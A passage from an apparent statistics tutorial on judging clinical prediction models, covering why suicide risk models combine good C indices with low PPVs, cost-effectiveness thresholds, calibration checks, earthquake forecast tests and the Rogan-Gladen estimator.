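Analysts often use a *bootstrap* instead of estimating the correlation. A bootstrap draws new random samples from the data and records how much the result varies between them. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes 1,000 such samples, drawn by person rather than by visit. Each draw includes all of a person's visits, so the intervals account for the similarity between those visits. If patients at the same hospital also resemble one another, the analyst would have to draw whole hospitals, and a study with only seven hospitals has few to draw from.

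## How well suicide risk models predict later deaths

Suicide is one of the most heavily studied rare outcomes, and some of the studies cover millions of visits. Many models have a C index of about 0.8, which researchers usually call good, but a PPV for suicide below 1%. Both figures can be correct for the same model because the C index measures how well it ranks people who later die by suicide above those who don't, while PPV is the proportion of people flagged as high risk who later die by suicide.

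### Why a high C index can go with a low PPV

To calculate the C index, an analyst pairs every person who had the event with every person who did not and finds the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half. The example of 100 events among 100,000 people gives 9.99 million pairs. Because that test returns only a yes or a no, its C index follows from the sensitivity of 80% and the specificity of 95%:

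- in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of pairs, the person with the event is positive and the other is negative, which is the right order;
- in 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23% of pairs, both people have the same result;
- in the remaining 1%, the order is wrong.

The C index is therefore 0.76 + 0.23 / 2 = 0.875, and the PPV of the same test is 1.6%. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people had the event instead of 100, the C index would still be 0.875 but the PPV would be 64%. The base rate doesn't affect the C index because it always compares one person who had the event with one who did not.

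A C index of 0.81 means that a person who has the event ranks, on average, higher than 81% of the people who do not. In the example, a service working down the list from the top would therefore reach the other 19%, about 19,000 people on average, before reaching a given person who has the event.

The index also gives every pair the same weight, although a service that can contact only 5% of people has no use for the order of the rest. What a given C index implies for the top of the list depends on the shape of the scores. Suppose they follow normal curves with the same spread in both groups, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. The C index is then Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate is Φ(d − 1.645). At a 1% false-positive rate, 2.326 replaces 1.645. With a base rate of 0.1%, this gives:

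| C index | Events found at a 5% false-positive rate | PPV | Events found at a 1% false-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 0.4% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.81 | 34% | 0.7% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 1.1% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 1.5% | 50% | 4.8% |

Even if a model had a C index of 0.95, which is very rare for predictions of future events, at least 95 of every 100 positive results would be false alarms.

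### Precision-recall curves and the top few percent

Machine-learning researchers call the PPV *precision* and the sensitivity *recall*. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall at every threshold. A useless test gives a flat line at the base rate, which is 0.1% here. For the model with a C index of 0.81, the curve passes through a precision of 1.4% at 14% recall, 0.7% at 34% and 0.3% at 66%. If both axes ran from 0 to 100%, the curve would lie almost flat along the bottom of the plot.

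The precision-recall curve shows what share of the people a model flags are false alarms, which the C index does not. But precision rises with the base rate, so a curve from psychiatric inpatients isn't comparable with one from the general population. And when the event is very rare, a model whose flagged group has seven times the average risk looks almost as bad on the plot as one that flags people at random.

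A third measure is the share of events among the people with the highest scores, such as the top 5%. It suits a service that knows how many people it can contact, and it has a simple relation to the PPV:

PPV = base rate × (share of events found / share of people flagged)

If the 5% of people with the highest scores account for 35% of the events, their risk is seven times the average. That risk, which is the positive predictive value (PPV), is 7% at a base rate of 1% and 0.14% at a base rate of 0.02%. Reporting the multiple and the base rate separately shows how much of a PPV comes from the model and how much from the population.

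### Pokorny, Carter and Belsher

Pokorny's *Prediction of Suicide in Psychiatric Patients* (1983) reported one of the first large prospective tests. He assessed 4,800 veterans admitted to a psychiatric service in Houston, using most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide, and followed them for about five years. Sixty-seven of them died by suicide, a base rate of 1.4%. Many of the measures were associated with later suicide, but no combination was useful for predicting which patients would die by suicide. One statistical rule flagged just over half of the suicides along with some 1,200 other patients, for a PPV of just under 3%. Pokorny concluded that it was not feasible to identify the particular people who would die.

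Clinicians continued to use questionnaires and checklists that sort patients into high and low risk. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of these scales and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide. That is about twice the PPV of Pokorny's rule, but we can't tell which predicts better without knowing the base rates and follow-up periods. The pooled PPV is also an average that depends on which populations were studied.

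Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths*, reviewed 17 studies of statistical models trained on health records. Most of the models ranked people well by risk, but most had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1% or less for suicide death. Belsher and colleagues then simulated models of varying accuracy in populations with varying base rates, and the PPVs stayed very low. The researchers doubted that such models were ready for practical use.

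In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated the positive predictive value (PPV) of a model with a positive likelihood ratio of 10, slightly above what they found in published models. The PPV would be 0.1% in the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year. It would be 4.8% among people who have just left a psychiatric hospital, 0.5% of whom die by suicide within a year. For repeat self-harm in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the base rate is 16%, it would be 66%.

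### Models in US health systems

The largest studies come from US health systems that link visit records to death records. Suicide is very rare in these data. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, 0.023% of visits to mental health specialists and 0.014% of general medical visits by people with a mental health diagnosis were followed by suicide within 90 days.

Spittal and colleagues tabulate the results of several of these models. In the study by Simon and colleagues that recorded 1,240 suicide deaths, the roughly 5% of visits to mental health specialists that scored above the threshold preceded 48% of the deaths. In a later study by the same group, of 2.07 million emergency department visits for mental health care, the 5% of visits with the highest scores preceded 35% of the deaths. A third model flagged only about 1% of visits, and these preceded 14% of the deaths. The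 last two results almost exactly match the normal curves for a C index of 0.81. The PPV was about 0.3% for all three, so more than 99 in 100 flagged visits were not followed by a suicide within 90 days.

One row in the same table looks wrong because it implies a likelihood ratio of over 850, while every comparable model has a ratio between about 7 and 13. In that row, Spittal and colleagues give a sensitivity of 39% and a PPV of 13.9% for data with 710 recorded events among 3,754,137 visits. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference, because a PPV of 0.139% gives a ratio of about 7. If the row is wrong, it may have raised their pooled likelihood ratio for suicide, which was 9.9 with an interval from 3.8 to 21.9.

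Models for psychiatric inpatients have higher PPVs, mainly because these patients are at higher risk. A 2025 model for US veterans who had been in a psychiatric hospital flagged about 4% of them, and this group accounted for 45% of the suicides over the next 180 days. The model's PPV was 1.6%, five times that of the outpatient models, even though it concentrated risk about as well as the best of them.

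### OxSATS

*Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* (Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler model, the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS). It estimates the risk of suicide within 6 and 12 months of an emergency visit for self-harm, from 11 items such as age, sex, recent psychiatric treatment and the method of self-harm. The researchers used national Swedish registers to develop the model on 37,523 people and test it on another 15,649 who lived in different regions. This tests whether the model works elsewhere in Sweden, with the same registers and health system, but not whether it works in another country.

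In the test regions, 108 people died by suicide within 6 months and 178 within 12 months. The C index was 0.77 for both periods. Fazel and colleagues had planned to define high risk as a predicted 12-month risk of at least 5%, but few patients reached that level. They preferred a 1% threshold, partly because more of the people who died by suicide had reached it.

At 6 months, this threshold had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71%. Among the 15,649 people, that corresponds to about 73 true positives and 4,500 false positives, a PPV of 1.6%. At 12 months, the sensitivity was 82% and the specificity 54%, or about 146 true positives and 7,100 false positives, a PPV of 2.0%. Specificity fell because predicted risk is higher over a longer period. The median was 0.5% for 6 months and 0.8% for 12 months, so many more people exceeded the same threshold.

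Only 18% of the deaths within 12 months occurred among people below the OxSATS threshold. Fazel and colleagues call this a considerable advance because other models typically leave more than half of the deaths in the low-risk group. Most of that difference comes from the choice of threshold. OxSATS flags 46% of patients at 12 months, and flagging 46% at random would find 46% of the deaths on average.

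| Model | Follow-up window | Share flagged | Share of deaths found | Ratio of the two | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, specialist visits | 90 days | 4% | 48% | 11 | 0.3% |
| Simon and colleagues, emergency visits | 90 days | 5% | 35% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Veterans after psychiatric inpatient care | 180 days | 4% | 45% | 12 | 1.6% |
| OxSATS | 6 months | 29% | 68% | 2.3 | 1.6% |
| OxSATS | 12 months | 46% | 82% | 1.8 | 2.0% |

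The veterans' model and OxSATS at 6 months have the same PPV for different reasons. The veterans' model flags a small group at 12 times the average risk, while OxSATS flags a large group at little more than twice the average risk in a population where suicide is more common. The normal-curve formula with a C index of 0.77 reproduces both OxSATS sensitivities to within about a percentage point. It also suggests that, at a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, OxSATS would flag only about 27% of the people who later died by suicide, so it too would miss most of them.

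About 2.0% of the people above the 1% threshold died by suicide within 12 months, compared with about 0.4% of those below it.

### The 2025 review of 167 models

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 articles describing 167 models. Researchers had run 29 external validations, covering only 14 of the models (8%). The median C index was 0.82 in the original studies and 0.81 in the external validations.

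These medians are only weak evidence that performance hardly drops in new data, because few models were externally validated and researchers may have chosen the more promising ones. The figure of 0.81 also mixes different outcomes. The median was 0.85 in validations that counted suicide attempts and deaths together, but 0.76 for suicide deaths alone. If the scores follow normal curves, a model with a C index of 0.76 would find about 26% of deaths at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 34% for a C index of 0.81. Of the 29 validations, 26 used US data.

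Researchers assessed calibration in only 9 of the 29 external validations (31%) and for 15 of the 167 models at development (9%). Calibration matters here because developers built a quarter of the models on data they had balanced, either by removing people without the event or by giving more weight to people with it. In one case, each suicide counted 124 times as much as each survivor. Balancing inflates the predicted risks without improving the ranking, and developers corrected the probabilities afterwards for only one of these models.

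All 167 models and 27 of the 29 validations were at high risk of bias on PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction studies. The most common reason was a missing or incorrect assessment of calibration, followed by too few events and poor handling of missing data. A high-risk rating therefore often means that it is unknown whether the predicted risks are accurate, and doesn't necessarily mean that the reported C index is too high.

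Some design faults are more serious. One study of suicide attempts set the prediction date by counting back from the attempt, or from the last recorded visit for people who made no attempt. Clinicians couldn't use such a model because they don't know the date of a future attempt. Other studies drew their comparison group from people who later had a hospital episode for another reason, so their models apply only to people who will be in hospital, whom clinicians can't identify in advance. Only 28 of the models (17%) came with enough information for others to calculate a patient's risk.

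In their review, Seyedsalehi and colleagues conclude that five models perform well in new data, and that blanket criticism of suicide prediction is not evidence-based. Four of the models are by Simon and colleagues. The fifth, OxMIS, estimates one-year suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. The only two validations at low risk of bias are both of OxMIS. Fazel and Fanshawe, who co-wrote the review, helped to develop OxMIS and OxSATS, so they were partly judging their own work when they assessed OxMIS favourably.

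Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies published up to April 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion. Several members of the team, including Carter, had also worked on the 2017 review of risk scales. In the cohort studies of suicide, the pooled C index was 0.69, the sensitivity 45% and the specificity 95%. Case-control studies of self-harm gave a pooled C index of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in cohort studies. Case-control designs exaggerated performance, as one would expect.

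Spittal and colleagues also calculated a positive predictive value of 6% for suicide, and concluded that machine learning does no better than the older risk scales. The similarity to Carter's 5.5% is weak support for this, because both figures depend on the base rate. They calculated the 6% for a population in which 0.7% of people die by suicide within a year, while the rate within 90 days of a specialist visit in the US data was 0.023%. Some of their negative predictive values can't be right. They give 90% and 96% for self-harm at a base rate of 2.1%, but any test better than chance would have a negative predictive value above 97.9%. The sensitivities and likelihood ratios are safer to rely on, and they agree fairly well with the results of the individual health-system models.

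### Should a low PPV rule these models out?

The two sides agree on most of the numbers but disagree about what they imply. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against using risk assessment tools to predict repeat self-harm. It recommends a psychosocial assessment for every patient who has self-harmed, in which a mental health professional talks with the patient about why they self-harmed and what help they need. NHS England repeated the advice in 2025. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind NICE's advice covered only two studies.

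Guidelines in Australia and New Zealand give similar advice. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, English clinicians must still write a "risk formulation" based on much the same factors as the tools, which may be one reason formal risk assessment continues there. In the US, a national task force doesn't recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care, but the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking everyone over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts.

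Spittal and colleagues make two main arguments against using models to allocate care. First, more than half of the people who die by suicide score below the usual thresholds, so a service that reserves its help for high-risk patients will deny it to most of those who die. Second, expensive services for patients above the threshold go largely to people who would have survived anyway. They add that several treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and brief follow-up contacts, reduce repeat self-harm in unselected patients, and that hospitals can offer these without ranking patients by risk.

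The first argument is strongest where a service could help everybody. If a hospital can offer follow-up to all its self-harm patients, withdrawing it from those with low scores would deny help to some of the people who will later die. If it can reach only 5% of patients, most of those who die will go without help however it chooses, so a model should be judged by whether it selects patients better than the alternatives. Random selection would reach 5% of the people who later die, while the health-system models reach 35 to 48%. In practice, the models need to be compared with the judgement of clinicians, who already decide whom to follow up most closely.

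Defenders of the models question the emphasis on PPV. Kessler, a suicide epidemiologist, replied to Belsher's review that a prediction's value also depends on how bad the outcome is and how well the response works. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low PPV may not matter if being called high-risk does no harm and the response has other benefits, such as preventing non-fatal self-harm. Fazel and colleagues add that most health systems can't offer every patient the recommended treatment after self-harm, such as 8 to 12 individual therapy sessions.

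Seyedsalehi and Fazel also want clinicians to use predicted probabilities instead of the labels "high risk" and "low risk". A 1% threshold puts patients with risks of 0.9% and 1.1% in different groups, even though their risks are nearly the same. With a probability, a clinician can require a higher risk for hospital admission than for a phone call, or a higher risk when the patient has a supportive family. Using probabilities still produces false alarms, because any level of risk at which a clinician decides to act becomes a threshold with its own PPV.

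At a PPV of 0.3%, detaining everyone above the threshold would mean detaining more than 300 people for each one who would otherwise have died, but phoning them all might still be worthwhile.

### How low can the PPV be?

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, put numbers on the defenders' argument. Kessler was one of the authors. They simulated a population of US adults with a primary care doctor, in which about 15 in 100,000 die by suicide each year. A hypothetical model flagged some of these adults, who then had a short assessment costing $76 and one of two interventions:

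- safety planning and follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and reduced suicide attempts by 17%;
- CBT, which cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%.

The researchers called a programme cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. To meet that threshold with a specificity of 95%, the model needed a sensitivity of at least 17% for phone calls and 36% for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The corresponding positive predictive values were 0.8% and 1.7% for suicide attempts, but only 0.07% and 0.15% for suicide deaths.

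These thresholds are so low because the interventions are cheap relative to the value of preventing a death. The minimum PPV is roughly:

minimum PPV = cost per person flagged / (share of deaths prevented × value of preventing one death)

At a PPV of 0.07%, phone calls would prevent about one death for every 8,500 people flagged. At about $171 per person, that is roughly $1.5 million per death prevented. CBT costs more per person but prevents more deaths, about one for every 1,400 people flagged at a PPV of 0.15%, so it also costs about $1.5 million per death prevented. These rough figures leave out the non-fatal attempts that both programmes also prevent.

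Several existing models meet at least one of the thresholds. Ross and colleagues cite three with sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity, all high enough for phone calls, but only the last is high enough for CBT. The health-system models' PPV of 0.3% exceeds both thresholds for suicide deaths, even though it covers only 90 days and the thresholds cover a year. However, this PPV is per visit, not per person, so the same person may be flagged many times. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* also reports favourable results from an economic model, with an average saving of about £300 per patient assessed.

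This is good evidence that a PPV below 1% does not by itself make a model useless. It is much weaker evidence that any particular programme would work, because the result depends on how effective the interventions are. If they worked half as well, the required PPVs for suicide deaths would double, to 0.14% and 0.30%, and CBT would be borderline at best. A stricter limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year would require a sensitivity of 57% even for phone calls, more than any of the three models achieved. The simulation also assumes that a fixed 8.8% of attempts are fatal, so in the simulation anything that prevents attempts prevents deaths in the same proportion.

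The estimates of the interventions' effectiveness came mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Patients who get an unexpected call because of a computer score may respond differently, and when Ross and colleagues wrote, there was no evidence on how well the interventions work in outpatients identified this way. They thought their results justified pilot projects but not large-scale use. Their analysis also left out staff training, the cost of installing a model and possible harms such as stigma. Three years later, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

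The same thresholds support NICE's position on patients who have self-harmed. In the OxSATS test regions, 1.1% of all patients died by suicide within a year, about seven times the PPV needed for CBT to be cost-effective. Even patients below the 1% threshold had a risk of about 0.4%, more than twice the required PPV. If the American costs and treatment effects applied to these patients, offering CBT to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm would be cost-effective, and a model would be useful only for deciding whom to treat first when therapists are scarce. In primary care, where the average risk is far below either threshold, offering an intervention to everyone would not be cost-effective, so a programme would need to identify the people at higher risk.

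## Comparing the predicted number of events with the observed number

The cost-effectiveness thresholds for phone calls and therapy apply to patients' actual risk, which may differ from the risk a model predicts. If a model predicts a risk of 0.3% for a group whose true risk is 0.03%, each death prevented will cost ten times as much as the service expected. To check for such errors, researchers add up the predicted risks, count the events that follow and compare the two totals. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that most external validations of suicide models skip this step.

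### Good ranking with the wrong frequencies

The C index depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can't be used to tell whether the predicted frequencies are wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave its C index at 0.91, but no woman's predicted probability could then reach the 10% at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

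*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with a C index of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% risk, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be selected for treatment using QRISK2-2011, compared with 206 using NICE Framingham.

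### Total, slope and curve

The simplest check on calibration is the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), where the expected number is the sum of everyone's predicted risks. For example, if 1,000 people each have a predicted risk of 0.2% and 100 people each have a predicted risk of 3%, the expected number is five. A ratio below 1 means the model predicted too many events, and a ratio above 1 means it predicted too few.

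Many papers instead report the *calibration intercept*, the amount one would have to add to the log odds of every prediction to make the predicted number of events equal the observed number. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means overprediction. When the event is rare, raising e to the power of the intercept gives approximately the O/E ratio, so an intercept of −0.69 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.5.

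A model can predict the total number of events correctly even when its predicted risks for particular groups are wrong. In the example of 100,000 people, 80 of the 100 events occur among people with a positive result and 20 among people with a negative result. If a model had predicted 95 events among the positives and 5 among the negatives, its overall O/E ratio would be exactly 1, but the ratio would be 0.84 among the positives and 4 among the negatives.

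The calibration slope detects this kind of error. To calculate it, an analyst fits the following equation to the outcomes:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds according to the model

The slope is b. For the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. In the example, the predicted odds of the event are 362 times as high after a positive result as after a negative one, while the observed odds are 76 times as high. The slope is ln(76) / ln(362), or 0.74, so the predictions are too extreme.

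The slope is a single number for the whole range of risks, while a *calibration curve* plots the observed frequency at each level of predicted risk. For a well-calibrated model, the curve lies close to the diagonal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues warn that it can depart from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope near 1, because errors in different parts of the range can offset each other. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 200 people with the event would require following about 200,000 people. For smaller studies, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope.

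They also describe a stricter standard, under which the predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics, but they consider it utopian. They advise against the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into arbitrary risk groups and returns a p-value. The p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error, and the test often misses real errors.

### The same ratio from many events and from few

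Suppose one model predicts 200 events and 100 occur, while another predicts 8 events and 4 occur. The O/E ratio is 0.5 in both cases, but only the first result shows that the model overpredicts.

The usual interval for the ratio of observed to predicted events treats the observed count as a draw from a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur when each one is rare and independent of the others. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The exact 95% limits for the mean leave 2.5% in each tail, like the exact limits for sensitivity. Dividing both limits for the mean by the predicted number gives the interval for the ratio.

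| Predicted | Observed | O/E ratio | Limits for the observed count | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 0.22 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.14 to 1.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 1.23 |

With 8 events predicted and 4 observed, the interval for the ratio of observed to predicted events includes 1. When a perfectly calibrated model predicts 8 events, 4 or fewer will occur about one time in ten. The result is also compatible with a model that predicts seven times too many events, so it isn't evidence of good calibration. If the ratio is 0.5, the interval first excludes 1 when the model has predicted 16 events and 8 have occurred. If a model predicts three events and none occurs, the study can't show that the model is wrong.

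### A ratio printed upside down

Published ratios are worth recalculating from the counts. *Bridging assessment and treatment for repeat suicidality in prisons* (Fazel, Heathcote and colleagues, 2025) describes a model the researchers developed for people in English prisons whose suicide risk management plan had just ended. It predicts whether staff will open another plan within 90 days because the person has harmed themselves or staff worry that they might. This outcome was common, occurring in 22% of cases. The researchers recruited a validation sample of 390 people from 13 prisons and had enough data to calculate predictions for 358 of them.

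The model predicted 84.8 new plans and staff opened 78, so the ratio of observed to expected is 0.92. The paper defines its ratio this way but reports 1.09, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.35. The reported figure appears to be expected over observed, since 84.8 divided by 78 is 1.09. Inverting the reported interval gives about 0.74 to 1.14 for observed over expected.

The intervals for both versions include 1, so the paper's conclusion that the total was about right still holds, though 78 events are too few to rule out an error of a quarter. The direction matters for correcting the model for local use. Anyone who took the printed figure at face value would multiply the predicted risks by 1.09, raising the predicted total to about 92, further from the 78 events that occurred.

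### Earthquake forecasts fixed in advance

Seismologists compare predicted and observed counts under stricter rules than most medical researchers do. In 2006 a working group began a five-year test of 17 forecasts for California earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) explains that the group had specified the data source, processing methods and measures of success in the experiment's design, so nobody could improve a forecast's result by redefining the region or the minimum magnitude after seeing the earthquakes.

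One of the measures is the *number test*. It uses two probabilities, which *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting models, writes as:

δ₁ = P(N ≥ observed number)

δ₂ = P(N ≤ observed number)

N is the number of earthquakes that would occur if the forecast were right. δ₁ is the probability that N is at least the number observed, and δ₂ is the probability that N is at most that number. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the forecast fails if either probability is below 2.5%. When N follows a Poisson distribution, this is the same as checking whether the exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected earthquakes (O/E) includes 1. With 8 earthquakes predicted and 4 observed, δ₁ is 96% and δ₂ is 10%, so the forecast passes.

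*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) used the test to compare 22 forecasts with the 40 earthquakes that occurred from 2011 to 2020. Six came from the original experiment. The other 16 were hybrids, which researchers made by combining the best original forecast with other models and fitting the result to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. All 22 failed the Poisson version of the test, most because they predicted too many earthquakes.

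However, the Poisson version is too strict because earthquakes aren't independent. A large one sets off aftershocks, so counts vary more from decade to decade than a Poisson distribution allows. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) calls the Poisson assumption clearly incorrect for two worldwide earthquake catalogues, and more so when smaller earthquakes are included. A common alternative is the *negative binomial* distribution, which has a separate parameter for the variance.

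The hybrid models for southern California predicted about 44 earthquakes per decade, but only 13 occurred in one of the two test regions there. A Poisson count with a mean of 44 has a standard deviation of 6.6, so the shortfall is 4.7 standard deviations. Bayona and colleagues instead estimated the variance from counts in past decades, which gives a standard deviation of 13.6 and a shortfall of 2.3 standard deviations. Even with this larger standard deviation, only a few of the 22 forecasts passed the test. The variance estimate is uncertain because records going back to 1932 contain fewer than eight full decades.

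Medical events can cluster too, for example when hospitals differ in ways the model doesn't record. If the variance of the count were four times its mean, roughly as in southern California, the interval for 100 observed and 200 predicted events would widen from 0.41–0.61 to about 0.34–0.74. The model would still clearly overpredict, but the interval for a ratio of 0.8 based on 100 events would then include 1.

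Bayona and colleagues attribute the overprediction to a relatively quiet decade. California had 83 earthquakes of this size in the 1990s and 53 in the following decade, compared with 40 in the test period. The figure of 44 per decade for southern California comes from the 22 earthquakes there in the five years used for fitting. Several hybrids had looked significantly better than the best original forecast on the data used to build them, but none did on the new data. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues report a similar test, with rules and models fixed in advance, in which the ranking of the models stayed stable over ten years.

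### The share of positives is not the base rate

A yes-or-no test doesn't directly predict a number of events. In the example, 5.1% of the people screened (5,075) test positive, but only 0.1% (100) have the event. Dividing events by positives gives 0.02, which doesn't measure calibration. The observed total should be compared with the predicted number of events, which is the number of positives multiplied by their expected risk, plus the number of negatives multiplied by theirs.

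Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can estimate the base rate from the share of positives before the follow-up is complete. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a short derivation. It starts from the overall share of positive results, which is also the denominator in Bayes' theorem:

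share positive = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives:

share positive = base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives the estimator:

base rate = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.05075 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00075 / 0.75 = 0.001, the correct 0.1%.

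Suppose the true specificity is 94.9% but the analyst still believes it is 95%. The test produces about 100 more false positives, so 5,175 people test positive. This raises the formula's estimate to 0.23%, more than twice the true base rate. If the true specificity were 95.1%, the formula would return −0.03%, which is impossible. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity therefore shifts the estimate by more than the true base rate. An error in the sensitivity has a much smaller effect. If the true sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would fall only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

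Ordinary validation studies don't measure specificity precisely enough to estimate a rare event's base rate from the number of positive tests. To reduce the standard error due to uncertainty in specificity to a quarter of the base rate, researchers would need to test about 1.35 million people known not to have the event. The number of positives also varies by chance. Even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, screening 100,000 people would give a 95% interval for the base rate from below zero to about 0.28%. Following all of them and counting 100 events would give an interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%.

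The estimator can be unstable even for a more common condition. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa where 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and 1 of 32 without it. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study's 32 people without HIV. If none of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

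### Why predictions and outcomes disagree

An O/E ratio far from 1 shows that something is wrong, but the ratio alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The table lists six common causes and the pattern each tends to produce.

| Cause | Typical pattern | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed base rate | Ratio off by a similar factor at every level of risk, slope near 1 | Event rates in the old and new populations |
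| Different case mix | Average predicted risk changes, with a mismatch if unrecorded characteristics differ too | Patients' characteristics in both populations |
| Overfitting | Too few events among people at high predicted risk, too many among those at low risk, slope below 1 | Slope and C index in data not used for fitting |
| Artificially balanced training data | Predicted odds far too high by a constant factor | How the developers sampled or weighted cases |
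| Missed events | Ratio below 1, at every level of risk if the losses are random | Completeness of the register, people lost to follow-up |
| Prevented events | Ratio below 1 mainly among people who received help | Records of who received what |

If a clinic sees more patients with a history of self-harm and the model includes that history, the predicted total rises along with the observed one, so a different case mix need not cause a mismatch. A mismatch can arise when patients differ in ways the model doesn't record. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of university hospitals, which may treat more patients with the event than regional hospitals do, for reasons the predictors only partly explain. They add that clinics may measure the same predictor differently, which shifts the predictions even if the patients are alike.

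Overfitting happens when developers fit too complex a model to too few events, so that it picks up chance patterns that don't recur in new patients. These patterns push some people's predicted risks up and others' down. Overfitting also makes the model worse at ranking people by risk, so a calibration slope below 1 together with a lower C index points to overfitting more strongly than either does alone. A different case mix can lower the C index too, so developers should also check the slope by resampling their own data, where the population stays the same.

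Balanced training data can make predicted risks far too high. Without a correction, the suicide model that gave each suicide 124 times the weight of a survivor would predict odds about 124 times too high. A person with a true risk of 0.1% would get a predicted risk of 11%, and for 100,000 such people the model would predict about 11,000 events instead of 100. This cause is easy to confirm from a description of the training, since the weight is known.

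A lower base rate, randomly missed events and balanced training data all reduce the ratio of observed to predicted events by a similar factor at every level of risk, so telling them apart takes information beyond the calibration curve. For instance, if an audit shows that the register misses 10% of suicides, a perfectly calibrated model should have a ratio of 0.9, and a ratio of 0.5 needs a further explanation. Prevented events also look like overprediction, although the predictions may have been accurate for what would have happened without help.

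Comparing base rates without checking the predictions themselves can also mislead. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model predicted too many cases in Innsbruck, although the higher base rate alone would suggest that it would predict too few. The intercept was −1.04, so the predicted odds were nearly three times too high on average, and the slope was 0.63. Some other difference between the two groups of patients, or a fault in the model, must have outweighed the higher base rate.

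### OxMIS in Finland

OxMIS, a model of one-year suicide risk in people with severe mental illness, shows how an error can be confined to one end of the range of predicted risks. Its developers built it on Swedish data with 17 predictors. Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland*, applied it to everyone in Finland whom mental health services had diagnosed with a schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorder between 1996 and 2017. Two of the model's developers were among the researchers. The researchers counted both certain and uncertain suicides, from a register that covers more than 99.7% of deaths, so missed events are unlikely to have distorted the result much. However, they kept people who emigrated during the year, and the Finnish register might not include those people's later deaths.

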